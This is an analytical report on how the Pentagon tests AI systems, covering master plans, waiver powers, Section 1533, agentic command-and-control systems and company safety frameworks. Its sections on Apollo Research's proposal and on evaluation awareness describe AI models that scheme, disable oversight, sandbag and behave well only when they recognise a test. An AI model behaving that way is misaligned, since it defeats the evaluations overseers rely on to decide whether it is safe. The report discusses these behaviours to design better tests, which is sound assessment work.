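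The strategy does commit the Pentagon to measures in advance, but they mostly concern speed and adoption. Staff must track how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. Heavy use is weak evidence that a model works, since a commander may insist that analysts open the vehicle detector on every shift. Mission impact is closer to what the soldiers need, but the strategy sets no threshold for it. The strategy also makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying models before setting benchmarks for it, which staff have 90 days to develop.

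### What the board can waive

The board's power stops at statute, which divides the master plan roughly as follows:

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E approves a major programme's operational test plans and funding | Section 4171 | No |
| Testers finish the operational test before full-rate production of a major weapon | Section 4171 | No |
| DOT&E reports the result to Congress | Section 4171 | No |
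| Developers stay out of setting the evaluation criteria | Section 4171 | No |
| The programme submits its plan 30 days before the decision | Manual on master plans | Apparently |
| The plan links each decision to measures and criteria | Manual on master plans | Apparently |
| The plan gives sample sizes, confidence and power where appropriate | Manual on master plans | Apparently |
| The milestone decision authority approves a smaller programme's plan | Manual on master plans | Apparently |
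| Testers keep an independent test dataset | Manual on AI | Apparently |

The documents leave the extent of the board's waiver power unclear. The strategy doesn't list the rules that the board may waive, and other laws may protect some of them. The manual on master plans also lets DOT&E approve exceptions for programmes on its oversight list, but the strategy doesn't specify whether the board can overrule the director on those exceptions.

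For a major programme, the law indirectly protects some of the items that the board can waive. If the board waived the decision table, DOT&E could still refuse to approve an operational test plan without clear measures. A vehicle-finding model that the Army buys as ordinary software lacks this protection. Its thresholds, sample size and withheld footage depend almost entirely on rules that the board could apparently waive.

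### The cases for speed and for oversight

The Pentagon argues that commercial AI improves so quickly that a model may be out of date before a conventional programme fields it. Hegseth wants small teams to give AI to operators, collect their feedback within days and update it faster than an enemy can adapt. Such field trials can uncover problems that a test on stored video would miss. The conventional system is also slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an earlier report with the same title, notes that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. The average had been 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019.

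Delay has a cost that testers can estimate. Suppose 20 vehicles approach the outpost each month, and analysts without the model report half of them in time. A new model has a three-in-four chance of raising that share to 80 per cent. It has a one-in-four chance of lowering it to 40 per cent, because false alarms distract the analysts. If the Army fields the model untested, it gains four timely reports a month on average:

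0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 4

Delaying fielding by a month for testing loses those four reports. If the test always identifies a bad model, the average gain afterwards is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 reports a month, half a report more than fielding the model untested, so it takes eight months of use to make up for the delay. But if a bad model would cut timely reports to 10 per cent, it takes about five weeks. The case for fielding quickly is strongest where failures are mild or soldiers would notice them quickly. It is weaker here because missing a vehicle is a serious failure, and soldiers may not learn of it until the vehicle arrives.

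The objection to the strategy is that it makes oversight negotiable. A fixed rule requires every programme to keep an independent test dataset unless it can justify an exception. When a board meets each month to remove barriers, testers have to keep justifying the rule instead, and each waiver may look harmless on its own. Such a board needs experienced people who can tell a pointless form from a necessary test, and DOT&E has had far fewer of them since May 2025.

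The strategy also calls for contracts to permit "any lawful use" of AI services the Pentagon buys. If suppliers can't restrict how troops use a model, the government has to rely more on its own testing to show which uses are unsafe.

GAO's December 2025 report gives some support to the complaint about slowness, but recommends a different remedy. The auditors compared the Pentagon's testing policies with practices at leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital replicas of the product and gather users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and for rapid prototyping and fielding, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. The auditors found the same gap in the documents they reviewed from eight programmes.

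GAO compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because tests tend to expose optimistic assumptions that managers made years earlier, although programmes often blame the testing for delays. If a programme waived the test, the fault would remain and soldiers would find it instead.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August 2026 letter from members of Congress, the Pentagon and the services had not yet addressed any of the recommendations. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered his own changes, including better test infrastructure, simpler testing requirements and less oversight of tests. GAO had finished its draft months earlier, so it didn't assess whether these changes would solve the problems it found.

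### Section 1533 and the 2027 bill

In the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress required a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to write one assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models (Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use and write procedures for reusing other agencies' assessments.

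| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary establishes the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary chooses organisations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the framework and a governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | The Secretary names a successor to the team |
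| 31 December 2030 | The team closes |

The Secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these deadlines, because they are in statute. It might be able to waive the framework's detailed rules, which the team will write. The framework is due almost 17 months after Hegseth set his 30-day target for new models.

The law leaves three gaps for a system like the vehicle detector. It defines a major AI system as one with at least 500 users in the Pentagon each year, among other conditions, which would exclude a detector that 40 analysts use to protect an outpost but could include a popular personnel tool. The required members of the team include technology, research and acquisition officials but not DOT&E, although the Secretary may add others. The section also sets no penalty for a poor assessment. Like section 4171,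 it requires the Pentagon to find out how well a system works but lets officials use one that performs poorly.

The 2027 defence authorisation bill could change these rules. The Senate committee's version contains provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House text, as posted on Bill Sponsor, has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, the senior posts that the 2025 reorganisation abolished.

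The bill met opposition for reasons that had little to do with testing. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. By mid-October, the Senate text had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The bill was still pending on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass it without new export controls on AI chips. A proposed framework for deploying AI rapidly depends on the same bill, so it had no legal force at that point.

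## Can a master plan work for general-purpose and agentic AI?

The vehicle-finding model has one task, and testers can count its mistakes. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can summarise a maintenance log, draft an order or write computer code, and users keep finding new uses for it. Developers can also turn one into an agentic system by adding tools, memory and the ability to take many steps towards a goal. In both cases, the drafters of a master plan have to choose measures before they know everything the system may do.

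### The exclusion of generative AI

The Department of Defense manual on testing AI does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Its promised update has no date. In mid-2026 the Department of War listed no change to the text, so the exclusion still stood.

A programme that buys a language model still needs a master plan, because the exclusion covers only the AI manual. But the plan does not have to include the AI-specific items, such as an independent test dataset or a monitoring plan. The manual would cover only part of some systems. For example, if the Army added a language model that turned the vehicle detector's alerts into a written report, the manual would apply to the detector but not to the language model, even though an error in the report could do as much harm as a missed truck.

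The Pentagon now uses generative AI widely. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) announced in June that more than 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. In six months they had entered tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials added Grok and ChatGPT to the platform in August.

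Test teams have to piece together guidance for these systems. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes a task force the Pentagon set up in August 2023 to develop, evaluate and monitor generative AI. CDAO and the non-profit Humane Intelligence also ran a pilot that examined three language models in two medical uses and found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that the results informed a playbook for the rest of the department. The February 2025 testing guidebook postponed the subject. DAU's log of policy changes, which runs to April 2026, lists no newer guide to testing AI, although it also omits the September 2025 guidebook on autonomy.

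Two orders from 2026 may produce something more specific. Hegseth's January strategy calls for a playbook for designing and deploying agents rapidly and securely, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum from June, gave defence and intelligence leaders until early October, 120 days, to submit standard test methods for national-security AI. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the methods could exist without being public. It also rescinded the 2024 memorandum that the task force had followed and its associated guidance. The assessment framework that Congress ordered in section 1533 is not due until June 2027.

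The AI manual makes CDAO responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI, but it is short of staff for related work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) recommends that CDAO address the workforce needs of its responsible AI programme. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing that work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

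### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their users and testers, has proposed using the master plan to fill part of this gap. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its abilities or aims. A model that schemes is unreliable and may also be hard to control.

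The proposal follows the ordinary order of defence testing:

1. Before testing, the agency states what results it expects and sets a minimum procedure for the tests. It could put both in the master plan.
2. Developmental testers look for misconduct in a controlled environment. For example, they check whether the model disables oversight, uses a forbidden tool, misrepresents facts or underperforms on purpose.
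3. Operational testers repeat the tests in realistic conditions. They start with unclassified information and few permissions, then gradually raise the stakes. Any worrying conduct sends the model back to developmental testing.
4. The agency compares the results with its stated expectations and decides whether the model is reliable and controllable enough.

Testers would also examine whether the measures for overseeing the model could limit the harm from misconduct that they had failed to detect.

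Until new government guidance arrives, Apollo Research wants agencies to write their expectations into prototype contracts as acceptable failure rates. Such rates would also work in the master plan, because testers could compare them directly with their results.

The proposal is attractive because it needs no new institution and would stop an agency from deciding after the test that three deceptive answers were tolerable. However, it contains no figures and no method for choosing them.

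### Setting an acceptable failure rate

The intended users would normally set the rate through a requirements document. They need to know how often they will rely on the model, how many failures people will catch, and how much damage the remaining failures could do.

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to write 200 intelligence summaries a day, or 73,000 a year. If one in 1,000 misrepresents the intelligence and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, about seven misleading summaries a year will reach a commander. If the headquarters can tolerate only one a year, the model's failure rate must be no more than one in 7,300. Testers would need about 22,000 runs without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

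The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on the use, and applying a rate set for one use to another could be dangerous. On GenAI.mil, one failure per 1,000 prompts would produce 20,000 failures in 20 million prompts.

An agency could instead require the model to fail no more often than its human analysts. Even at the same error rate, the model could pose a greater risk, because analysts tend to make different mistakes, while a single model could make the same mistake in every office that uses it.

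For some conduct, such as disabling oversight, the users may refuse to accept any failures. The drafters can't set the required failure rate at zero, because no finite number of runs can show that a model will never do something. They could instead require the test to establish that the rate is below a set limit, such as one in 10,000, and also require testers to stop after any confirmed instance and return the model to its developers.

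Some failures are also hard to define. Apollo Research's list includes intentional lying, but a tester can't tell from a false summary whether the model meant to deceive. A workable definition might count any summary that contradicts a report that, according to the system's logs, the model had opened. This would include honest mistakes, which would mislead the commander just as badly.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

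By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 runs without misconduct show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. This holds only if the runs are independent, resemble real use, and let testers notice every failure. If any of these conditions fails, the same clean result is compatible with a much worse model:

| What happened in the 3,000 runs | Highest failure rate in use that the result allows |
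|---|---|
| All the conditions held | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Testers would have noticed only half the failures | About 1 in 500 |
| Testers ran 60 scenarios 50 times each, with a correlation of 0.2 between runs of a scenario | About 1 in 90 |
| The model recognised 90 per cent of the runs as tests and behaved well in those | About 1 in 100 |
| The model recognised 99 per cent of the runs as tests and behaved well in those | About 1 in 10 |
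| The model recognised every run as a test and behaved well | No limit |

The last three rows concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. They assume that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of the 3,000 runs as tests, only the other 300 provide evidence about how it behaves in real use. Adding runs helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. If it recognises them all, a million clean runs provide no more evidence about real use than 3,000 do. A model that recognises tests may still behave equally well in real use, but the tests can't show that it does.

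In May 2026, Apollo Research warned that evaluation awareness can undermine security assessments. It called for evaluators to have deeper access to models' internal workings, as well as their answers. A master plan could require testers to check each run for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and to calculate the limit only from runs without such signs. The plan's drafters would have to define these signs before testing. The programme would also have to negotiate access to the models' internal workings, because the AI manual's contract terms don't cover the models for which evaluation awareness matters most.

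Apollo Research's move from developmental to operational testing may help, since a model should find it harder to tell a realistic exercise from real work. Raising the stakes gradually is sensible for safety, but it weakens the early evidence, because a model with few permissions and nothing secret to read has little opportunity to misbehave. Even if it behaves well for 3,000 runs at that stage, testers still need new runs after they give it access to classified files.

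### Eight assumptions behind conventional tests

Agentic systems cause problems even when they have no hidden aims. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods can support such promises.

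They screened 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. From the descriptions of the methods, they identified eight assumptions that testers make about a system, in four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | Why an agentic system weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and sample each class | Its behaviour is a chain of actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
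| Specifiability | They can specify its inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | They know which tools and platforms it will use | Its set of tools and helper agents can grow after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Stability | Results remain valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can alter its behaviour while the software stays the same |
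| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Each part behaves in the full system as it did alone | Agents pass one another loosely worded results, and plans that are sound separately can conflict |
| Supervisability | A person can understand it and intervene in time | It adapts, delegates and acts quickly, so the operator's understanding can fall behind |

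In one of their examples of the first assumption, a system proposes moving two military units. A maintenance unit would change support areas, and the unit protecting the main attack would move an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups both proposals under "unit reassignments" and samples only one could miss the dangerous order.

Small error rates also matter more in long chains of actions. If each step is correct 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no error. The actual success rate could be higher or lower, because an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it, so testers have to measure complete tasks.

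Some of these weaknesses also affect the vehicle detector, whose video frames are correlated and whose results can go out of date. Richard and colleagues argue that agentic systems weaken all eight assumptions. They inferred this from the systems' properties and descriptions of the methods, without running any tests. Classified programmes may already have answers, and public documents may omit what experienced testers do. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap in the published methods than of how often fielded agents will fail.

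### A picture of the sea

In one scenario in the study, a system maintains a shared picture of the sea for a naval task group. It combines data from surface radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports. When it finds a gap in the picture, it selects which platforms to query. It also carries the picture from one watch to the next, so incoming officers don't have to start again.

A conventional master plan might require the picture to include at least 90 per cent of the vessels in the area. Suppose it includes 95 per cent in calm seas and 85 per cent in rough ones. The weather may not fully explain the difference, because the system may also have consulted aircraft on the calm days and submarine sensors on the rough ones. Repeating some runs with a fixed list of sources would help the testers separate the effect of the weather from that of the system's choices.

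The system also decides where the gaps are. If it overlooks an area, it may report that its picture is complete when three ships are missing. Testers therefore need their own record of every ship's position and logs of every query the system made.

Its memory creates a problem that a short exercise would miss. Richard and colleagues describe how the system passes both observations and its own inferences to the next watch without marking which is which. On Monday it might infer that a slow-moving contact is a fishing boat. By Thursday, several officers have inherited that label, so the system doesn't ask an aircraft for another look. Because the software hasn't changed, the usual triggers for a retest don't apply.

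If the navy cleared the memory before each watch, the system would stay as testers first saw it but lose the continuity that made it useful.

### Narrower claims and evidence that expires

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record of test methods can't support a broad claim, such as that an agentic system is reliable for command and control. They think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature. For the naval system, these might be:

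- **A bounded mission:** the claim covers one sea area, a stated list of sensors and the task of tracking surface vessels.
- **A correct path as well as a correct result:** the system finds the vessels without consulting sources it has no authority to use.
- **Limits that software enforces:** a separate program blocks any query that would make a submarine transmit and reveal its position.
- **Known variation:** testers repeat the same exercise 50 times and report the spread of results as well as the average.

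Drafters can attach thresholds to most of these claims. Enforced limits are especially useful because testers don't have to predict every query the agent might generate, but they still have to test whether the limits work.

Testers would have to gather some of the evidence after fielding, so the decision to field the system would remain under review. Where they can't obtain evidence, Richard and colleagues recommend that programmes define when existing evidence expires and assign someone to own the remaining uncertainty. Similar controls exist in fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, though nobody has tested them for agents in military command.

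An expiry date applies even if nobody reports a change, unlike the retest triggers for the vehicle detector. Testers could start the naval system's exercises with memories that are one day, one week and one month old. If performance held with the week-old memory but not the month-old one, the plan could make the evidence expire after seven days of continuous memory. The responsible officer would then have to clear the memory, repeat a short test or withdraw the system. Adding a sensor or helper agent would end the approval sooner.

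A retest date alone is a crude control, because the system could store more inferences in its memory in a busy week than in a quiet month. The drafters might also limit how much the system may store before a retest.

The study's ten proposed claims cover specifiability, stability and composability, but they leave open the important question of whether a person can supervise the system. The researchers set that question aside because answering it requires experiments with people, and because operators can't learn how far to trust a system until testers have established how it normally performs. A plan that relies on an officer to catch the false fishing boat would still need to test separately whether officers catch it.

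### Adding an assurance case

A threshold sets the result a system must achieve in testing, but it gives no reason to expect that result to hold in use. An assurance case supplies that reason through an argument that links evidence to claims about the system. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weakest part of an assurance case for agentic systems.

For the naval system, the claim could be that the picture includes at least 90 per cent of surface vessels in one sea area during the first seven days of continuous memory. The evidence might be an exercise in which the system missed six of 128 independent vessels, which would meet the pass mark calculated earlier for a threshold of 0.90. The argument would be that the exercise used the same sensors, similar traffic and memories up to seven days old. If the task group then sailed into a busy strait, that argument would no longer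 hold, even though the score would be unchanged.

The drafters could put the claims, thresholds and planned argument in the master plan before testing, then add the evidence as it arrives. This would reveal some weaknesses early. For example, someone who had to explain why one-day exercises were enough to show how a system would perform during a month at sea might ask for longer exercises while there was still money to run them.

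An assurance case works best as a supplement to thresholds, because a skilled writer can argue persuasively for almost any result, especially after seeing it. If the system found only 80 per cent of vessels, the programme shouldn't be able to excuse that result by arguing that the exercise was unusually difficult. The threshold prevents this. The assurance case adds an explanation of when a passing score no longer applies.

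### Approving a use or approving a model

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit, raised a more basic difficulty in comments on a proposed US testing standard. It compared general-purpose AI with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Testers know the classifier's inputs, its outputs and what a mistake could do. A general-purpose model accepts far more kinds of input, and testers can't easily list its abilities and risks beforehand. The Forum therefore asked for separate testing guidance for such models. The comparison is sound, although the Forum's member companies have an interest in rules that suit them.

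This objection is strong against a master plan that approves a language model for everything, but much weaker against one that approves the model for a defined use. If the model summarises maintenance logs for truck mechanics, for example, the drafters know who will use it, which records it will read and what happens if it leaves out a brake fault. They can define a measure, such as the share of serious faults that appear in the summary, and set a threshold for it. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions". Testers can assess that only after someone has stated the requirement and the conditions.

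The Forum also noted that developers usually add safeguards to a model before deploying it, so the finished system may behave differently from the model alone. It observed that testers can evaluate some risks only in the application. The Pentagon's medical pilot, with its two defined uses, is closer to testing the application than a general benchmark would be.

Approving AI separately for each use also suits the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models. If a master plan covers the maintenance task, testers can reuse its threshold and withheld logs to test each new model.

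Tests of the model itself are still necessary, because a mechanic could ask the maintenance assistant for help with something dangerous, and a tendency to deceive users could appear in any job. AI companies set capability thresholds for some dangerous abilities. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency is also taking a leading part in a voluntary government programme that tests models. Programmes that use the same version of a model could share the results of such tests. Each would still have to test its own use, because a low rate of deception across general tasks doesn't show that the assistant notices brake faults.

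The main practical problem is the number of uses. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, according to GAO. A well-staffed department could write a proportionate test plan for each of those, but not for each of hundreds of thousands of agents. Officials would have to group agents by what they can do and how much harm they could cause. Thousands of agents that format meeting notes could share a short plan, as long as software prevents them from opening a targeting database. An agent that is given that access becomes a different use and needs its own approval.

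## How AI companies' safety frameworks compare with a master plan

A master plan sets the performance a system must reach before troops can rely on it. An AI company's safety framework instead sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. A high score therefore supports fielding the vehicle-finding model, while a high score on a test of biological weapons knowledge can mean that a language model needs those safeguards.

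Too few clips in a test may lead evaluators to reject a good vehicle detector, whereas bad prompting will make a language model look less capable than it is, and the company may then release it without the safeguards it needs. In October 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

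### How companies define a dangerous ability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research.

A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold covers novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes,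 there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and "otherwise" means in a world with only the AI models of 2023.

The 2023 baseline is good drafting, because small improvements could otherwise add up to a dangerous ability without any single model looking like a big step. The FDA likewise compares each update with the original device.

But these describe an ability, and evaluators still need a way to test for it. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In a master plan's terms, the company has written the operational question but hasn't yet set the measure, the pass mark or the sample size.

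The threshold for automated research comes closest to having a number. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

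Even so, people disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the company's conclusion that it has not in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November test results. The review cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This estimate doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's rule concerns the overall pace of progress. The company had amended the rule in July to clarify that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

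OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach. It tracks three areas of ability. One is biology and chemistry, and another is cybersecurity, where OpenAI made an unusually quick decision in August 2026. After several days of internal evaluations of Astra, a model it had not yet released, the company concluded one night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

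"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because an unclear result counts against the model, as it does for the vehicle detector. But the detector's plan also sets the required confidence before testing, whereas OpenAI's announcement attributes the conclusion to test results and expert assessments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds a related gap in the sections on safeguards, which don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

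### Anthropic's policy beside a master plan

Of the company frameworks, Anthropic's has a detailed public record of amendments, which makes it a useful one to compare with the Pentagon's rules.

| Question | Master plan for a major weapon | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the measures in advance? | Yes, in the decision table | It describes the abilities but doesn't name the evaluations |
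| Does it give numerical pass marks? | Yes, normally from the requirements documents | None for biology; some figures for automated research |
| Does it state the amount of testing? | A sample size for each event, or a process for choosing one | No sample sizes; a risk report every three to six months |
| Who approves? | DOT&E approves the plan before the operational test | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report after the evaluations |
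| Who can change the criteria, and with what notice? | The owners of the requirement and the plan's approver; the final plan is normally due 30 days before the decision | The board, on a proposal from the same two officials; the new text may appear on the day it takes effect |
| What must follow from a result? | A report to Congress, after which production may proceed even if the weapon failed | Stated safeguards and a published explanation of why the benefits justify the risks |

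The fourth row matters most. An outside official approves the Pentagon's test before anyone knows the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a member of his staff decide what the results mean after seeing them, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some powers of oversight. The company needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

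Anthropic must get an outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk, though the trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. They have 30 days to comment, so they may comment after the company has made its decision.

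In other respects Anthropic is more open than the Pentagon, which keeps most of its AI master plans private. The company publishes every version of its policy with a list of changes and shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches anonymously.

### The biology thresholds in use

Anthropic applies the thresholds in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. There it labels the lower weapons threshold CB-1 and the higher one CB-2.

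In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold, and called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same two verdicts, again with some uncertainty about CB-2. The company's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, treated that model as having reached CB-1.

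Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic sells the same model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

To judge Mythos 5.2 against CB-2, Anthropic had people use it on demanding scientific tasks. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card give these results:

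- Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4.
- No report, for this or any earlier model, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited loosely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were.

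The first two results suggest that the model saved experts a lot of work. At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 120 hours, seven and a half times the 16 hours in the participants' answers. The last two results suggest that the work was still not good enough to replace a leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and recognising which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

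Anthropic had already fixed the definition of CB-2 in May, including the 2023 baseline. But its policy has no rule for turning a feasibility score or a number of working days saved into a decision, so the company had to weigh the results after seeing them. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

Anthropic could have answered him in advance with a decision rule. For example, it might have written that it would treat the model as crossing CB-2 if any report scored at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but readers could see that a score of 3 was well short of it, and Anthropic would have to explain why the verdict stayed the same if the next model scored 7. If publishing the threshold would help attackers, the company could give it to an outside evaluator before the test.

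Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it did harm. Each model has so far been modestly better than the last, but one may eventually overcome the weaknesses that held the others back. The small size of the exercise supports his doubt. If a new model enabled one person in 20 to produce a workable design, and 16 people tried separately, the chance that all would fail is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 per cent. Some participants worked in teams, so there were fewer independent attempts and a greater chance of missing the jump.

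Exercises with experts are also slow and expensive to repeat, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September verdict, pointed out this reliance on human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of dated from May. Automated tests are easier to run on every version, but a model may do well on them and still be of little use in a laboratory.

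Safeguards are already partly in place, so a wrong verdict on CB-2 would matter less than it otherwise might. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced safeguards for both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5, even though it judged the model to have crossed only the lower threshold. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to building a weapon. Evaluators could then measure something narrower than whether a model can replace a specialist altogether.

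If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them, to a wider range of uses. It would also tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon, but it would not have to withdraw the model. The policy recommends much stronger security across the industry at this level, but Anthropic does not promise to provide it alone.

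### When a company changes its own rules

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main promise was simpler. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the company could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

Version 3.0 removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold for automated research in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its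 competitors and can't make a strong argument that the model is safe.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, raises the concern that other companies might now weaken their own commitments, but also argues that an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. Both points seem right. The new policy describes more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it makes a pause depend on the company's own view of how close its rivals are, and the company loses money if it decides that they are far behind.

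Anthropic made a less conspicuous change on 26 May, when it rewrote the CB-2 threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, records that the earlier wording covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for a leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification and said it would track the threat better.

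Two days later Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, so its staff had probably seen most of that model's results when they changed the wording. The June verdict on Mythos 5 also used the new definition. It's unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed CB-2 as previously written, because Anthropic believed that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, while the old wording concerned teams with fewer resources. Under the amendment procedure suggested earlier for the vehicle detector, Anthropic would have reported its verdict under both definitions.

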